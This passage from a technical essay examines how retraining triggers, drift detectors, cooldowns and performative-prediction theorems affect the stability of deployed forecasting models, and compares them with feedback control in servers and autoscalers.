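For self-defeating predictions, this standing error is smaller than the threshold (at most 0.56*T* at *b* = −0.8), but at *b* = 0.9 it can reach 10*T*. Suppose a video has a stable signal of 0.05 and a response coefficient of 0.9, so its predicted share of plays should settle at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.03, no prediction from 0.2 to 0.8 sets off the trigger, because a prediction of 0.2 produces a true share of 0.23 and one of 0.8 produces 0.77. Two platforms could show the same video to similar audiences and settle on very different figures,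 even though both monitors showed good accuracy. Lowering the threshold narrows the range, but noise limits how low an operator can set it.

Dead bands nevertheless have a sound justification when each adjustment is expensive. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, describe a 1963 result by Box and Jenkins about machine tools. If every adjustment has the same fixed cost, running off target has a cost proportional to the squared error, and the process wanders at random, the cheapest policy is to wait until the forecast error leaves a band around the target and then correct all of it. Later work found that a similar policy is best even when adjustments are free, if each one may go wrong, as refitting a model to limited data can.

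A rough calculation indicates how wide the band should be. Let *C* be the cost of a retraining, *a* the weekly cost per unit of squared mismatch, and τ the standard deviation of the weekly outside drift. If weekly changes are small compared with *T* and each retraining brings the mismatch to zero, the average wait between retrainings is *T*²/τ² weeks and the mean squared mismatch is *T*²/6. The total weekly cost is lowest when

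$$T^4 = \frac{6C\tau^2}{a}.$$

The best threshold rises only with the fourth root of the retraining cost, so if retraining costs sixteen times as much, the best threshold doubles.

Box and Jenkins assumed that the operator knows how the process responds and can hit the target. Full retraining misses the target whenever *b* is not zero. A mismatch that has just reached *T* becomes *pT* after the update, so its next random walk starts closer to the edge of the band. The average wait is multiplied by 1 − *p*², and at *b* = −0.8 the service retrains about 2.8 times as often as it would with a step of 5/9. This unnecessary retraining can happen without a sudden shock, and each retraining may look justified because the mismatch did exceed the threshold.

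### Noise that triggers retraining

A monitor estimates the mismatch from a limited number of trips, so its readings vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose the service checks once a week and the errors in the readings are independent and Gaussian. If the true mismatch is zero, a threshold of two standard deviations in either direction triggers retraining in 4.6 percent of weeks, or about 2.4 times a year. A threshold of three standard deviations triggers it in 0.27 percent of weeks, or about once every seven years.

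These rates are for one monitored quantity checked once a week. Daily checks at three sigma give about one false alarm a year. A team that monitors fifty independent input features weekly, and retrains when any of them passes three sigma, would retrain without cause six or seven times a year.

A false alarm can also cause real ones if the service fits the new model to the same unlucky week that set off the trigger. An error of ε then moves the forecast by ηε and causes a real mismatch of η(1 − *b*)ε, which is the gain times the original error. On the main road with full retraining, the gain is 1.8, so a false reading of three sigma causes a real mismatch of 5.4 sigma. The next three retrainings reduce it to 4.3, 3.5 and 2.8 sigma. One false alarm therefore causes at least three further retrainings, even without more noise, and the 2.4 false alarms a year at a two-sigma threshold lead to roughly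 ten retrainings.

When a prediction is self-fulfilling, the harm is harder to detect. At *b* = 0.9 with full retraining, the same three-sigma error shifts the prediction by three sigma but leaves a mismatch of only 0.3 sigma, so the monitor reports success while the prediction remains displaced.

Without a trigger, every update would add noise. At *b* = −0.8, weekly full retraining makes the forecast wander around its resting point with a standard deviation of 1.67 sigma, compared with 0.50 sigma when each update takes a half step. Hardt proves a similar bound for training on one example per deployment. With a constant step, the average squared error may not fall to zero, but it stays below a ceiling that falls as the step shrinks. A dead band contributes to stability mainly by preventing updates, which avoids most of this wandering.

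### How detectors trade false alarms against delay

A higher threshold lowers the number of false alarms but lets real changes continue for longer. The simplest detector, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, compares each reading on its own with fixed limits. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also uses earlier readings. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives its rule as

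$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - \delta),$$

with an alarm when *g* exceeds a limit λ. Here *x* is the latest reading and δ is an allowance that the detector subtracts each time, so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. (This δ is unrelated to the regularisation penalty.) A second sum catches changes in the other direction.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, calculates the average number of checks before an alarm for a three-sigma chart and for a CUSUM with δ = 0.5 and λ = 5, both in sigma. The same formula it uses for the three-sigma chart also gives the two-sigma column:

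| Real shift | Two-sigma chart | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 22 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 14 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 6 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 sigma | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly checks, the three-sigma chart takes ten months on average to detect a one-sigma shift. CUSUM takes ten weeks and raises fewer false alarms, because a lasting shift adds about half a sigma to the sum every week while noise largely cancels. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for very large shifts.

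Every detector faces a trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower limit on the delay when false alarms are rare. If α is the permitted rate of false alarms per check, the delay is at least about |ln α|/*D*, where *D* measures how different the data look before and after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit. For a shift of *h* sigma in Gaussian readings, *D* is *h*²/2, so cutting false alarms to a tenth adds about five checks to the delay for a one-sigma shift and eighteen for a half-sigma shift. The theory assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. It also treats the change as an outside event, whereas in a retraining loop each alarm leads to a new model and possibly to another change.

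Several detectors designed for machine learning make the same trade-off in other ways. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far readings depart from their running mean and raises an alarm when the total moves too far. ADWIN keeps a variable-length window of recent readings. When the averages of the window's older and newer parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part and reports drift. The operator sets how strong the evidence of a difference must be.

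*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM). DDM tracks the sum of a classifier's error rate and that rate's standard deviation, and records the lowest sum so far. It gives a warning when the sum reaches two standard deviations above the lowest error rate, and declares drift at three. If the lowest error rate was 10 percent after 1,000 predictions, the warning level is 11.9 percent and the drift level is 12.8 percent. If the sum falls back below the warning level before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and changes nothing.

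When DDM signals drift after a warning, it trains a new model only on the examples collected since the warning. This suits an abrupt outside change, because all older data are out of date. It is risky in a self-defeating loop because, unless the service has released another model since the warning, all those examples were collected under the current one. Training only on them is full retraining, which has the highest gain.

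EDDM, a variant of DDM, measures how far apart the errors are. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) warns that EDDM may raise frequent alarms early in learning, when errors can be close together. If the detector restarts with every new model, each release begins another such period, and an alarm during it could trigger the next retraining.

Comparisons of drift detectors rank them inconsistently. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found that ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley did well on streams with and without drift, while EDDM and STEPD reacted quickly but raised many false alarms. EDDM raised so many that its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0 percent. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted known changes into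 seven real data sets, compared 14 detectors, and found STEPD among the best and Page-Hinkley among the worst.

Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Cerqueira's team chose each detector's settings on six data sets and tested them on the seventh, and attributed much of STEPD's success to this tuning. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) stresses that results are sensitive to the threshold the user picks. An operator should therefore measure false alarms and detection delay on the service's own records before relying on any published ranking.

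Most of the detectors in that benchmark need true outcomes, which the benchmark supplied immediately. When outcomes arrive late, the alternative is to use detectors that monitor only the inputs, but Cerqueira and colleagues note that these miss changes that affect only the outcomes. They also found gradual changes harder to detect than abrupt ones.

*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) shows how much a missed change can increase a model's loss. The trigger compares the distribution of recent inputs with a reference and retrains the model when the difference is two standard deviations above its moving average. In three of four domains, it performed as well as retraining at every step, with 2 to 15 percent as many retrainings. On heart recordings, its average loss was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for retraining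 at every step. Shikhman attributes the difference to changes in how the recordings relate to the diagnosis.

The moving average can hide a steady trend. If the monitored difference rises steadily, the average lags behind it by a constant amount, and the estimated standard deviation grows to match that lag. Ignoring noise, Shikhman's formulas then put the difference one standard deviation from the average, below the limit of two. A steep trend may set off the trigger when it begins, but it won't once it is established.

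### Hysteresis in retraining and rollback

Hysteresis uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping retraining. In the table of retraining counts, stopping at half the starting threshold raised the count on the main road from 11 to 14, so hysteresis does not reduce retraining after a single large shock. It does make errors in later readings less likely to restart retraining. With a single threshold of one minute, retraining stops at a mismatch of 0.86 minutes, and an error of 0.15 minutes in the next reading is enough to restart it. With a separate stopping threshold of half a minute, retraining stops at 0.44 minutes, and restarting it takes an error of more than 0.56 minutes.

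Replacing one model with another also calls for hysteresis. If a service always deploys whichever of two models scored better last week, and the two are equally good, it will switch between them in about half of all weeks, or 26 times a year. Requiring the challenger to win by two standard deviations of the difference in scores reduces this to about 1.2 times a year. When conditions change and the challenger really is better, the same margin delays the switch, and it blocks any improvement too small to clear it.

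Rollback (restoring an earlier model) can create another feedback loop. Suppose the main-road service with *b* = −0.8 keeps both the 20-minute and the 29-minute forecasts, and each week deploys whichever would have been closer the week before. While drivers see 20 minutes, the drive takes 29, so the 29-minute forecast would have been closer by nine minutes and the service deploys it. The drive then takes 21.8 minutes, so the 20-minute forecast would have been closer by 5.4 minutes and the service restores it. The two forecasts keep alternating every week.

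A margin of six minutes would stop the alternation after the first switch, but it would leave drivers with a forecast of 29 minutes for a drive of 21.8 minutes. A margin cannot supply the 25-minute forecast, because neither model produces it. Each comparison is also an unfair test of the model not in use, because the other model's forecast shaped the traffic.

### Cooldowns and late outcomes

When outcomes arrive late, the monitor keeps reporting the old mismatch after retraining has corrected it. This happens in the main-road example with *b* = −0.8, a step of 5/9, roadworks that add ten minutes and outcomes that arrive two weeks late. The first retraining moves the forecast from 25 to 30.6 minutes, exactly the new resting point. The next two weekly checks still use trips from before the correction, so the service retrains after both and the forecast climbs to 34.1 minutes. When outcomes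 from this overshoot arrive, the service retrains three times in the other direction. It takes 15 retrainings over 20 weeks to get back to the state it reached after the first.

A three-week cooldown removes the other 14. By then the service has a full week of outcomes from the new forecast, and the mismatch is zero. A two-week cooldown is one check too short, so the cooldown has to be longer than the label delay. It should also cover the time it takes to collect enough outcomes for a reliable reading. Autoscalers, which add and remove servers as demand changes, use cooldowns for a similar reason.

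Cooldowns do not change the pole. With full retraining at *b* = −1.5 and three weeks between updates, errors grow more slowly, but each is still 1.5 times as large as the last. The three-week cooldown also limits false retrainings to about 17 a year, but each one still disturbs the forecast.

If the world changes again just after a retraining, the service cannot correct the new error until the cooldown ends. That may be acceptable for driving times but is much harder to accept for loans, whose outcomes can take years. Quality engineers sometimes do the opposite and make the monitor more sensitive after a restart. The control-chart textbook describes starting CUSUM halfway to its limit after a process restarts, in case the repair failed. For a one-sigma error, this cuts the average time to an alarm from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent. A service can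 combine the two approaches if it keeps the monitor active during the cooldown, counts only outcomes produced by the new model, and sends any alarm to an engineer.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The order and direction of past retrainings can help an operator identify the fault, although real loops often combine several.

| Fault | Typical retraining record | Remedy | Cost when the world really changes |
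|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Isolated retrainings in no consistent direction | Wider dead band, CUSUM, hysteresis | Small changes remain and larger ones wait for more evidence |
| Delay | Several retrainings one way, then several back | Cooldown longer than the label delay | A second change waits for the cooldown to end |
| Gain, with *b* below −1 | Direction reverses every time and the changes grow | Smaller step or regularisation | Smaller steps may follow the change more slowly |
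| Gain, with *b* above 1 | Same direction every time, with growing changes | Regularisation | The prediction settles away from its own outcome |

Small steps are a poor precaution when outcomes do not respond to predictions. At *b* = 0, full retraining corrects the tenfold shock at once, while half steps take four retrainings and give users worse forecasts in the meantime.

With regularisation, the monitor has to subtract the lasting mismatch that the penalty causes, or its threshold has to exceed it.

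Some policies respond to moderate drift with a cheaper action than retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses two drift thresholds for a credit-risk model. The operator does nothing below the lower threshold and retrains above the upper one. Between them, the operator recalibrates the model if its probabilities have become unreliable, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers. Retraining is assumed to cost five times as much as recalibration. Recalibrating instead of retraining saves money, but it does not necessarily lower the gain. In the affine model, when people respond to the predicted number itself, recalibrating it to the latest average outcome is the same update as full retraining and has the same pole.

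Factories handle the gain more directly. The control-chart textbook describes automated processes that use CUSUM to detect a shift and estimate its size, then adjust a machine setting by the amount needed to cancel it. This requires knowing how the setting affects the output. A retraining service could estimate the equivalent relation from its first correction, if the roadworks stay the same in the meantime. On the main road, a step of 5/9 for the second update would then bring the forecast to its resting point after two retrainings instead of eleven.

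## Theorems on repeated retraining

A single forecast has one response coefficient, but a deployed model can have thousands of parameters, and changing any of them can alter both which cases arrive and how they turn out. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, therefore replaced the coefficient with a map from models to data. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces cases *z* drawn from a distribution *D*(θ). Full retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

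$$\theta_{k+1} = G(\theta_k) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error. A model is performatively stable if *G* leaves it unchanged.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem depends on three quantities. The sensitivity *L* limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one into the other.) The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The curvature γ is the lowest rate at which that slope rises with the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

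$$\rho = \frac{L\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

full retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ.

The proof follows the difference between two models once round the loop. Suppose the operator could deploy either θ or θ′. The resulting data differ by at most *L* times the distance between the models. Moving the data that far changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. Because the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, this shifts the best fit by at most the change in slope divided by γ. Together, these steps give

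$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer by a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and setting θ′ to that model gives the rate of convergence.

For the affine forecast with squared error, β equals γ and ρ is |*b*|. To show that the limit is exact, Perdomo and colleagues use an outcome that is always one more than the prediction, so *b* = 1. Retraining then gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. An outcome of 1 − *m* also has ρ = 1. A forecast of 0.2 then produces an outcome of 0.8 and vice versa, so full retraining alternates between them, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. A half step reaches 0.5 in one update, but no step size helps in the first example.

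In control terms, ρ is the worst-case gain for one pass around the loop, from a change in the deployed model to the change in its replacement. (It corresponds to the size of the pole under full retraining, not to the product η(1 − *b*).) It assumes that the strongest response of the data always coincides with the strongest reaction of the fit, and it ignores sign. When ρ is above 1, the loop may therefore oscillate, diverge or converge. ρ also doesn't reflect the benefit of small steps. Perdomo and colleagues analyse taking one small gradient step on the loss per deployment, and their convergence guarantee requires an even smaller *L* than the one for full retraining. But in the affine model, small enough steps converge for every *b* below 1, including *b* = −3, where ρ is 3.

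Their credit-scoring simulation also converged in some settings outside the guaranteed range. It used records of 18,357 borrowers and let simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only slightly, and failed to converge when they could change them a lot. When each round of retraining took only a single gradient step, none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition, but those that allowed only slight changes still converged.

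The guarantee depends on the curvature of the loss as much as on the response. If the loss is a hundred times as curved in one direction as in another, the guarantee requires *L* to be below 0.01. Without curvature, even a very weak response does not guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is the outcome times θ, with θ between −1 and 1. If the outcome is 0.01θ, retraining jumps between the two ends, because the best fit to any positive outcome, however small, is −1 and the best fit to any negative outcome is 1. Regularisation helps here by adding curvature.

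With limited data, errors in earlier fits also affect each new fit, because they changed the data it learns from. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows that the error of a retrained model is approximately normal, with a variance that accumulates over all earlier rounds. In the affine model, the variance grows towards σ²/(1 − *b*²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single fit's error. At *b* = −0.8, this gives a standard deviation of 1.67σ, the same value found earlier for weekly full retraining.

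A stable model is not always the most accurate one, as a coin-toss example by Perdomo and colleagues shows. The example has two groups of equal size. For one choice of parameters, the model predicts a success rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group, whose true rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the second group mirrors the first. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts 0.75. Squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 0.83 and the true rate is 0.77, because more extreme predictions make the outcomes more predictable. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would report a mismatch for the more accurate model, and retraining would replace it with the less accurate one.

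### Decisions taken at a cut-off

The theorem requires similar models to produce similar data, so it does not apply when a cut-off causes a jump in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cut-off for extra help.

In an extreme version, which has the same mathematics as an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a school predicts each student's chance of graduating and helps those with predictions below 0.5. Students who get help always graduate, and the others never do. Every prediction below 0.5 is therefore too low and every other prediction is too high, so no stable model exists. If the model starts by predicting 0, repeated full retraining makes its prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

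The school's cut-off removes the only possible resting point, whereas a retraining trigger, which is also a cut-off, adds resting points because the service does not retrain a model within the dead band. In the school example, every prediction misses its outcome by at least 0.5, so a trigger with a lower threshold fires after every release. With a threshold of 0.6, the service would keep a model that predicts between 0.4 and 0.6, but full retraining produces only predictions of 0 and 1.

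### Several learners and chaos

For several learners, Zhang and colleagues use the convergence condition that the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values is below 1. Each learner's ρ measures how its data respond to all the models together. For the two navigation services with *b* = −0.8 each, the combined value is 1.6, which equals the magnitude of the pole of their joint loop.

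Piliouras and Yu (2022) study what happens far beyond such limits in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. Their learners all predict the same outcome, which moves against their predictions. Each learner gives its inputs positive weights that add up to 1. In each round, it multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss, then rescales the weights. Under some technical conditions, the weights converge to the stable model if the learning rate is small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, the dynamics become chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough, even with only two inputs. That influence can come from one powerful learner or many weak ones, so a small fixed learning rate does not protect a growing group from chaos.

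Chaos here means chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. There are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but also keep moving apart. Cycles of every length also exist.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, the stable model puts a weight of 0.7 on the first input. With a combined influence Λ of 14 and a learning rate η of 0.05, their formula takes that weight from 0.2 to 0.998, then to 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Near the stable model, the formula has a pole of 1 − 4.2η(1 + Λ), which matches the partial-update formula with *b* = −Λ and a step of 4.2η. The pole is −2.15 at these settings, and stability would require a learning rate below about 0.032.

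The affine model therefore predicts where this loop loses stability but not how the loop behaves afterward. A clipped affine forecast eventually alternates between two values, whereas these weights swing irregularly. An operator looking for a regular cycle would not find one and might mistake the swings for noise or outside drift. The chaotic swings also persisted in simulations where the learners estimated the slope from small samples.

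The average weight is much steadier than the individual weights. Each update changes the log-odds of the weight by −15 times the weight's signed distance from the stable value, 0.7. Because the log-odds stay within fixed limits, the distances above and below 0.7 have to cancel over time. After 100 rounds the average weight is within 0.01 of 0.7, although the individual weights are still swinging.

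### Worlds that respond gradually

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the convergence theorems from data that depend only on the current model to data that also depend on earlier models. In the paper's version of gradual change, as Farina and Perdomo describe it, a fraction *a* of the distribution moves each round to what the current model would produce, and the rest stays as it was.

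In the affine model, this gradual response has the same effect as a partial update. Full retraining every round has the pole 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), so the response rate *a* replaces the step size η. If drivers with *b* = −1.5 complete half of their adjustment each week, the pole is −0.25, and weekly full retraining is stable.

Waiting longer between updates can make this loop unstable. If the service retrains every *n* weeks on the newest week's data, the pole becomes

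$$1-\bigl(1-(1-a)^n\bigr)(1-b).$$

For the same drivers it is −0.88 with two weeks between updates and −1.19 with three, because the drivers have more time to overreact before the service corrects the forecast. A cooldown that keeps late labels from doing harm can therefore destabilise a loop whose users respond slowly. An operator who lengthens the cooldown may also need a smaller step.

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study controllers that change the dynamics of the system they control, such as a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In a navigation service, the equivalent would be forecasts that change how much drivers trust them, and so change *b*. The paper calls a controller performatively stable if it is the best one for the dynamics it causes. Its condition for a unique stable controller limits a weighted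 sum, over time, of the system's sensitivities to the policy. A small sum of sensitivities is enough if the system is reliably stable. In an unstable system, the early sensitivities have to be smaller than the later ones, because the effects of early changes pass through every later step.

### Why strong effects make stable models hard to find

When ρ is above 1, a stable model may exist even though retraining does not reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the data change continuously with the model, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters have fixed limits. (A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.) Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model when ρ is above 1 is PPAD-hard.

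PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists amounts to following a path that may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in the class. The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a fast general method unlikely.

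The hardness begins just above ρ = 1, even for squared error with an affine response. The worst cases for reaching an accuracy of ε have ρ no greater than 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.0015. The affine case is hard because the parameters have limits. Without limits, the stable model is the solution of a system of linear equations. When each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, finding the stable model also requires determining which parameters end at a limit, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

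Another of their results requires no assumption about PPAD. For some more complicated responses with ρ barely above 1, any procedure that learns only from the outcomes of retraining needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases with many parameters. For a single forecast with a continuous response, an operator can find a stable value by repeatedly halving the range, whatever the size of *b*. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether the hardness extends to the standard model in which applicants adjust their features to satisfy a classifier, and suspect that this case may be easier. More regularisation would bring ρ below 1, but they warn that it can remove the meaningful stable models.

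### Stability through a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness and the problem of cut-offs by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero, whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such a learner deploys the models θ₁ to θ_T, the mixture that gives each of them equal weight satisfies, on average over the samples,

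$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\ell(z;\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\ell(z;\theta')+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who chooses each round's data after seeing the model, and no population can respond more harmfully than that. The rest of the proof deals with the differences between the sampled data and the distributions they come from. These differences average to zero because the learner fixes each model before its data arrive.

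Training on all past data is a no-regret method for losses with enough curvature, but training only on the latest data is not. In the school example, the latest-data rule alternates between 0 and 1 and has a squared error of 1 every time, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. Training on all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. It also stabilizes the forecasts in the road example with *b* = −1.5, which are 0.6, 0.35, 0.538, 0.506 and 0.502. Each new outcome gets less weight than the previous one did, so the step size shrinks automatically.

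The guarantee improves slowly. For a single prediction between 0 and 1 with squared error, Farina and Perdomo's bound for this method is (ln *T* + 1)/*T* after *T* updates, which is still 0.095 when *T* = 52.

The same argument applies to several learners. If each uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their joint choices is stable, regardless of how many learners there are or how strongly they influence the data.

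Farina and Perdomo suggest that these results help explain why common learning methods do not cause runaway feedback. These methods do avoid an endless chase after changing data, but they can still drive a self-fulfilling prediction to its limit. In the video example with *b* = 1.2, training on all past data raises the predicted share of plays from 0.2 to above 0.9 in 29 retrainings. The prediction then continues towards 1, which counts as a stable result. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stability can be a poor goal, since in some constructed cases the stable solutions have the highest loss.

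### How many deployments a stable mixture needs

A no-regret learner may need many deployments, each of which takes time and money. In a second paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to about *d* log(1/ε), where *d* is now the number of parameters, not the label delay, and ε is the permitted distance from stability. Halving ε then adds a number of deployments roughly proportional to *d*, whereas it at least doubles the number a no-regret learner needs.

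The procedure narrows the range of possible parameters. The operator deploys a model from the middle of the remaining range, collects data and estimates the slope of the loss. The slope determines which side of the range to discard. Once the remaining range is small enough, the operator uses the recorded slopes to calculate a weight for each deployed model, without further deployments.

The school therefore deploys predictions of 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The first is too high and the later ones are too low. The tenth is within 0.001 of the cut-off. If the school gives half the weight to the tenth model and half to the model that predicts 0.5, half the students graduate. The best single prediction for the combined outcomes is 0.5, which is hardly better than the mixture.

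Farina and Perdomo also prove that when ε is below 1/*d*, no method can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. A platform that releases a few dozen models a year might therefore manage the procedure for a model with a few adjustable parameters, but not for one with thousands.

The loss must also be convex in the parameters, and neural network losses generally are not. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability.

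If ρ is at most 1, the operator can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the weighted average of those in the mixture, and this model is also stable. This holds even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

### Running a mixture in a live service

A school using the mixture would pick one of the mixture's models at random for each student. Both models in the example predict about 0.5, but only one leads to extra help, so the school would in effect allocate help by lottery. Two identical students could receive different treatment, and the school would have to justify that.

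A navigation service should draw one model for everyone on a given evening. If it drew a model separately for each driver, some drivers would see one forecast and some the other, and the traffic would respond to the combination. The theorem would not describe that traffic because it assumes that each model's data were collected while that model was deployed alone.

The monitor would also have to assess the mixture as a whole. In the school example, each model always misses by about 0.5, so a separate trigger for each model would keep firing, but the signed errors cancel when the monitor averages them across both models. The random draws help with monitoring because they supply the deliberate variation an operator needs to measure how people respond.

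### What changes when a monitor triggers the updates

Most of these theorems assume an update in every round and no monitor. The result of Perdomo and colleagues can be extended to triggered retraining if the data depend only on the current model. Suppose the trigger compares the deployed model with a fresh fit and fires when they are more than *T* apart. Between updates nothing changes, and each update multiplies the distance to the stable model θ\* by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, the trigger therefore stops firing after a finite number of updates, and the model it leaves in place satisfies

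$$\|\theta-\theta^*\| \le \frac{T}{1-\rho}.$$

This agrees with the earlier limit of *T*/(1 − *b*) for self-fulfilling forecasts and is looser for self-defeating ones, because ρ ignores the sign.

The extension fails if the data respond gradually, because the time between updates then affects the pole. It also does not apply directly to the mixture theorem, which requires a no-regret learner. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether their approach covers gradient methods that make many updates before releasing a model. Triggered retraining also leaves long gaps between releases.

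The drift detectors ADWIN and DDM also conflict with training on all past data, because they discard older data when they report drift. In the school example, each early release reverses the outcomes, which looks like abrupt drift. If the detector discards the old data each time, the model trains only on the latest data, and its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 again.

Keeping all the data also has a drawback when the world itself changes. Suppose nobody reacts to the forecast and driving times rise by one minute every week. After a year, a forecast fitted to all earlier weeks is 26 minutes too low. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee still holds, even in the form they prove for data that depend on the whole history, because it compares the learner only with the best fixed forecast for the year, which by then is also about 26 minutes too low.

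## Recorded instabilities in servers, autoscalers and adaptive controllers

The convergence theorems for retraining depend on assumptions that operators can seldom check. Engineers who control servers can test for instability more easily, because they can change a setting, read the effect within minutes and repeat the experiment. Diao and colleagues recorded an instability on an Apache web server while trying to hold its processor load at 50 percent. They ran the server without feedback for 300 seconds, then switched on a badly designed controller, and the load began to oscillate more and more widely. The oscillation stopped growing only because processor load cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent.

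Diao and colleagues explain that the controller overreacted to random variation in the load readings. This noise caused small initial errors, which the controller enlarged by overcorrecting. The road forecast with *b* = −1.5 reached its limit cycle in the same way.

### How a controller's gain moves the poles

Diao's team also worked on IBM's Lotus Notes mail server, where an engineer can predict the loop's behaviour before closing it. Administrators limit how many users may connect, which in turn limits how many requests the server handles at once. To measure the connection, the team ran a test workload of e-mail traffic and fitted an equation to one-minute averages. Abdelzaher and colleagues give it as

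$$y(k) = 0.43\,y(k-1) + 0.47\,u(k-1),$$

where *y* is the number of requests in progress and *u* is the user limit, both counted from a normal operating point. If an administrator raises the limit by 100, the number of requests is up by 47 after one minute, then by 67, 76, 80 and 81. It approaches 82, because the lasting effect of a change is 0.47/(1 − 0.43) = 0.82 times its size. The pole is 0.43, so the server settles in about five minutes without oscillating.

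Feedback changes the poles. An integral controller adjusts the user limit every minute by a gain *K* times the current error. The sensor, a program that reads the server's log file, responds gradually too, and Abdelzaher and colleagues give an equation for it as well. Combining the equations for the server, the sensor and the controller gives these values:

| Controller gain *K* | Size of the largest pole | Time to settle within 2 percent |
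|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | almost 5 hours |
| 1 | 0.84 | 23 minutes |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9 minutes |
| above 35.6 | above 1 | never |

These values assume that the controller uses each reading in the minute it arrives. If it waits until the next minute, the largest stable gain falls from 35.6 to 7.2. At a gain of 1, the server could still respond seven times as strongly before the delayed loop became unstable. This margin is useful because the relation between users and requests changes over time.

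Even a stable loop can adjust too often. Abdelzaher and colleagues describe a controller that moves memory between different uses in IBM's DB2 database to speed it up. Each move causes extra disk traffic, so frequent moves can slow the database instead. Adapting so often that it does more harm than good is called thrashing. A drift monitor can make a retraining pipeline thrash too, if false alarms repeatedly cause the pipeline to replace a good model with one fitted to less data.

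### Autoscalers that cannot add half a machine

An autoscaler adds and removes whole machines, and this restriction can make a well-tuned loop oscillate. Lim, Babu and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Control in Cloud Computing*, controlled a web service on a cluster of virtual machines. They began with an integral controller,

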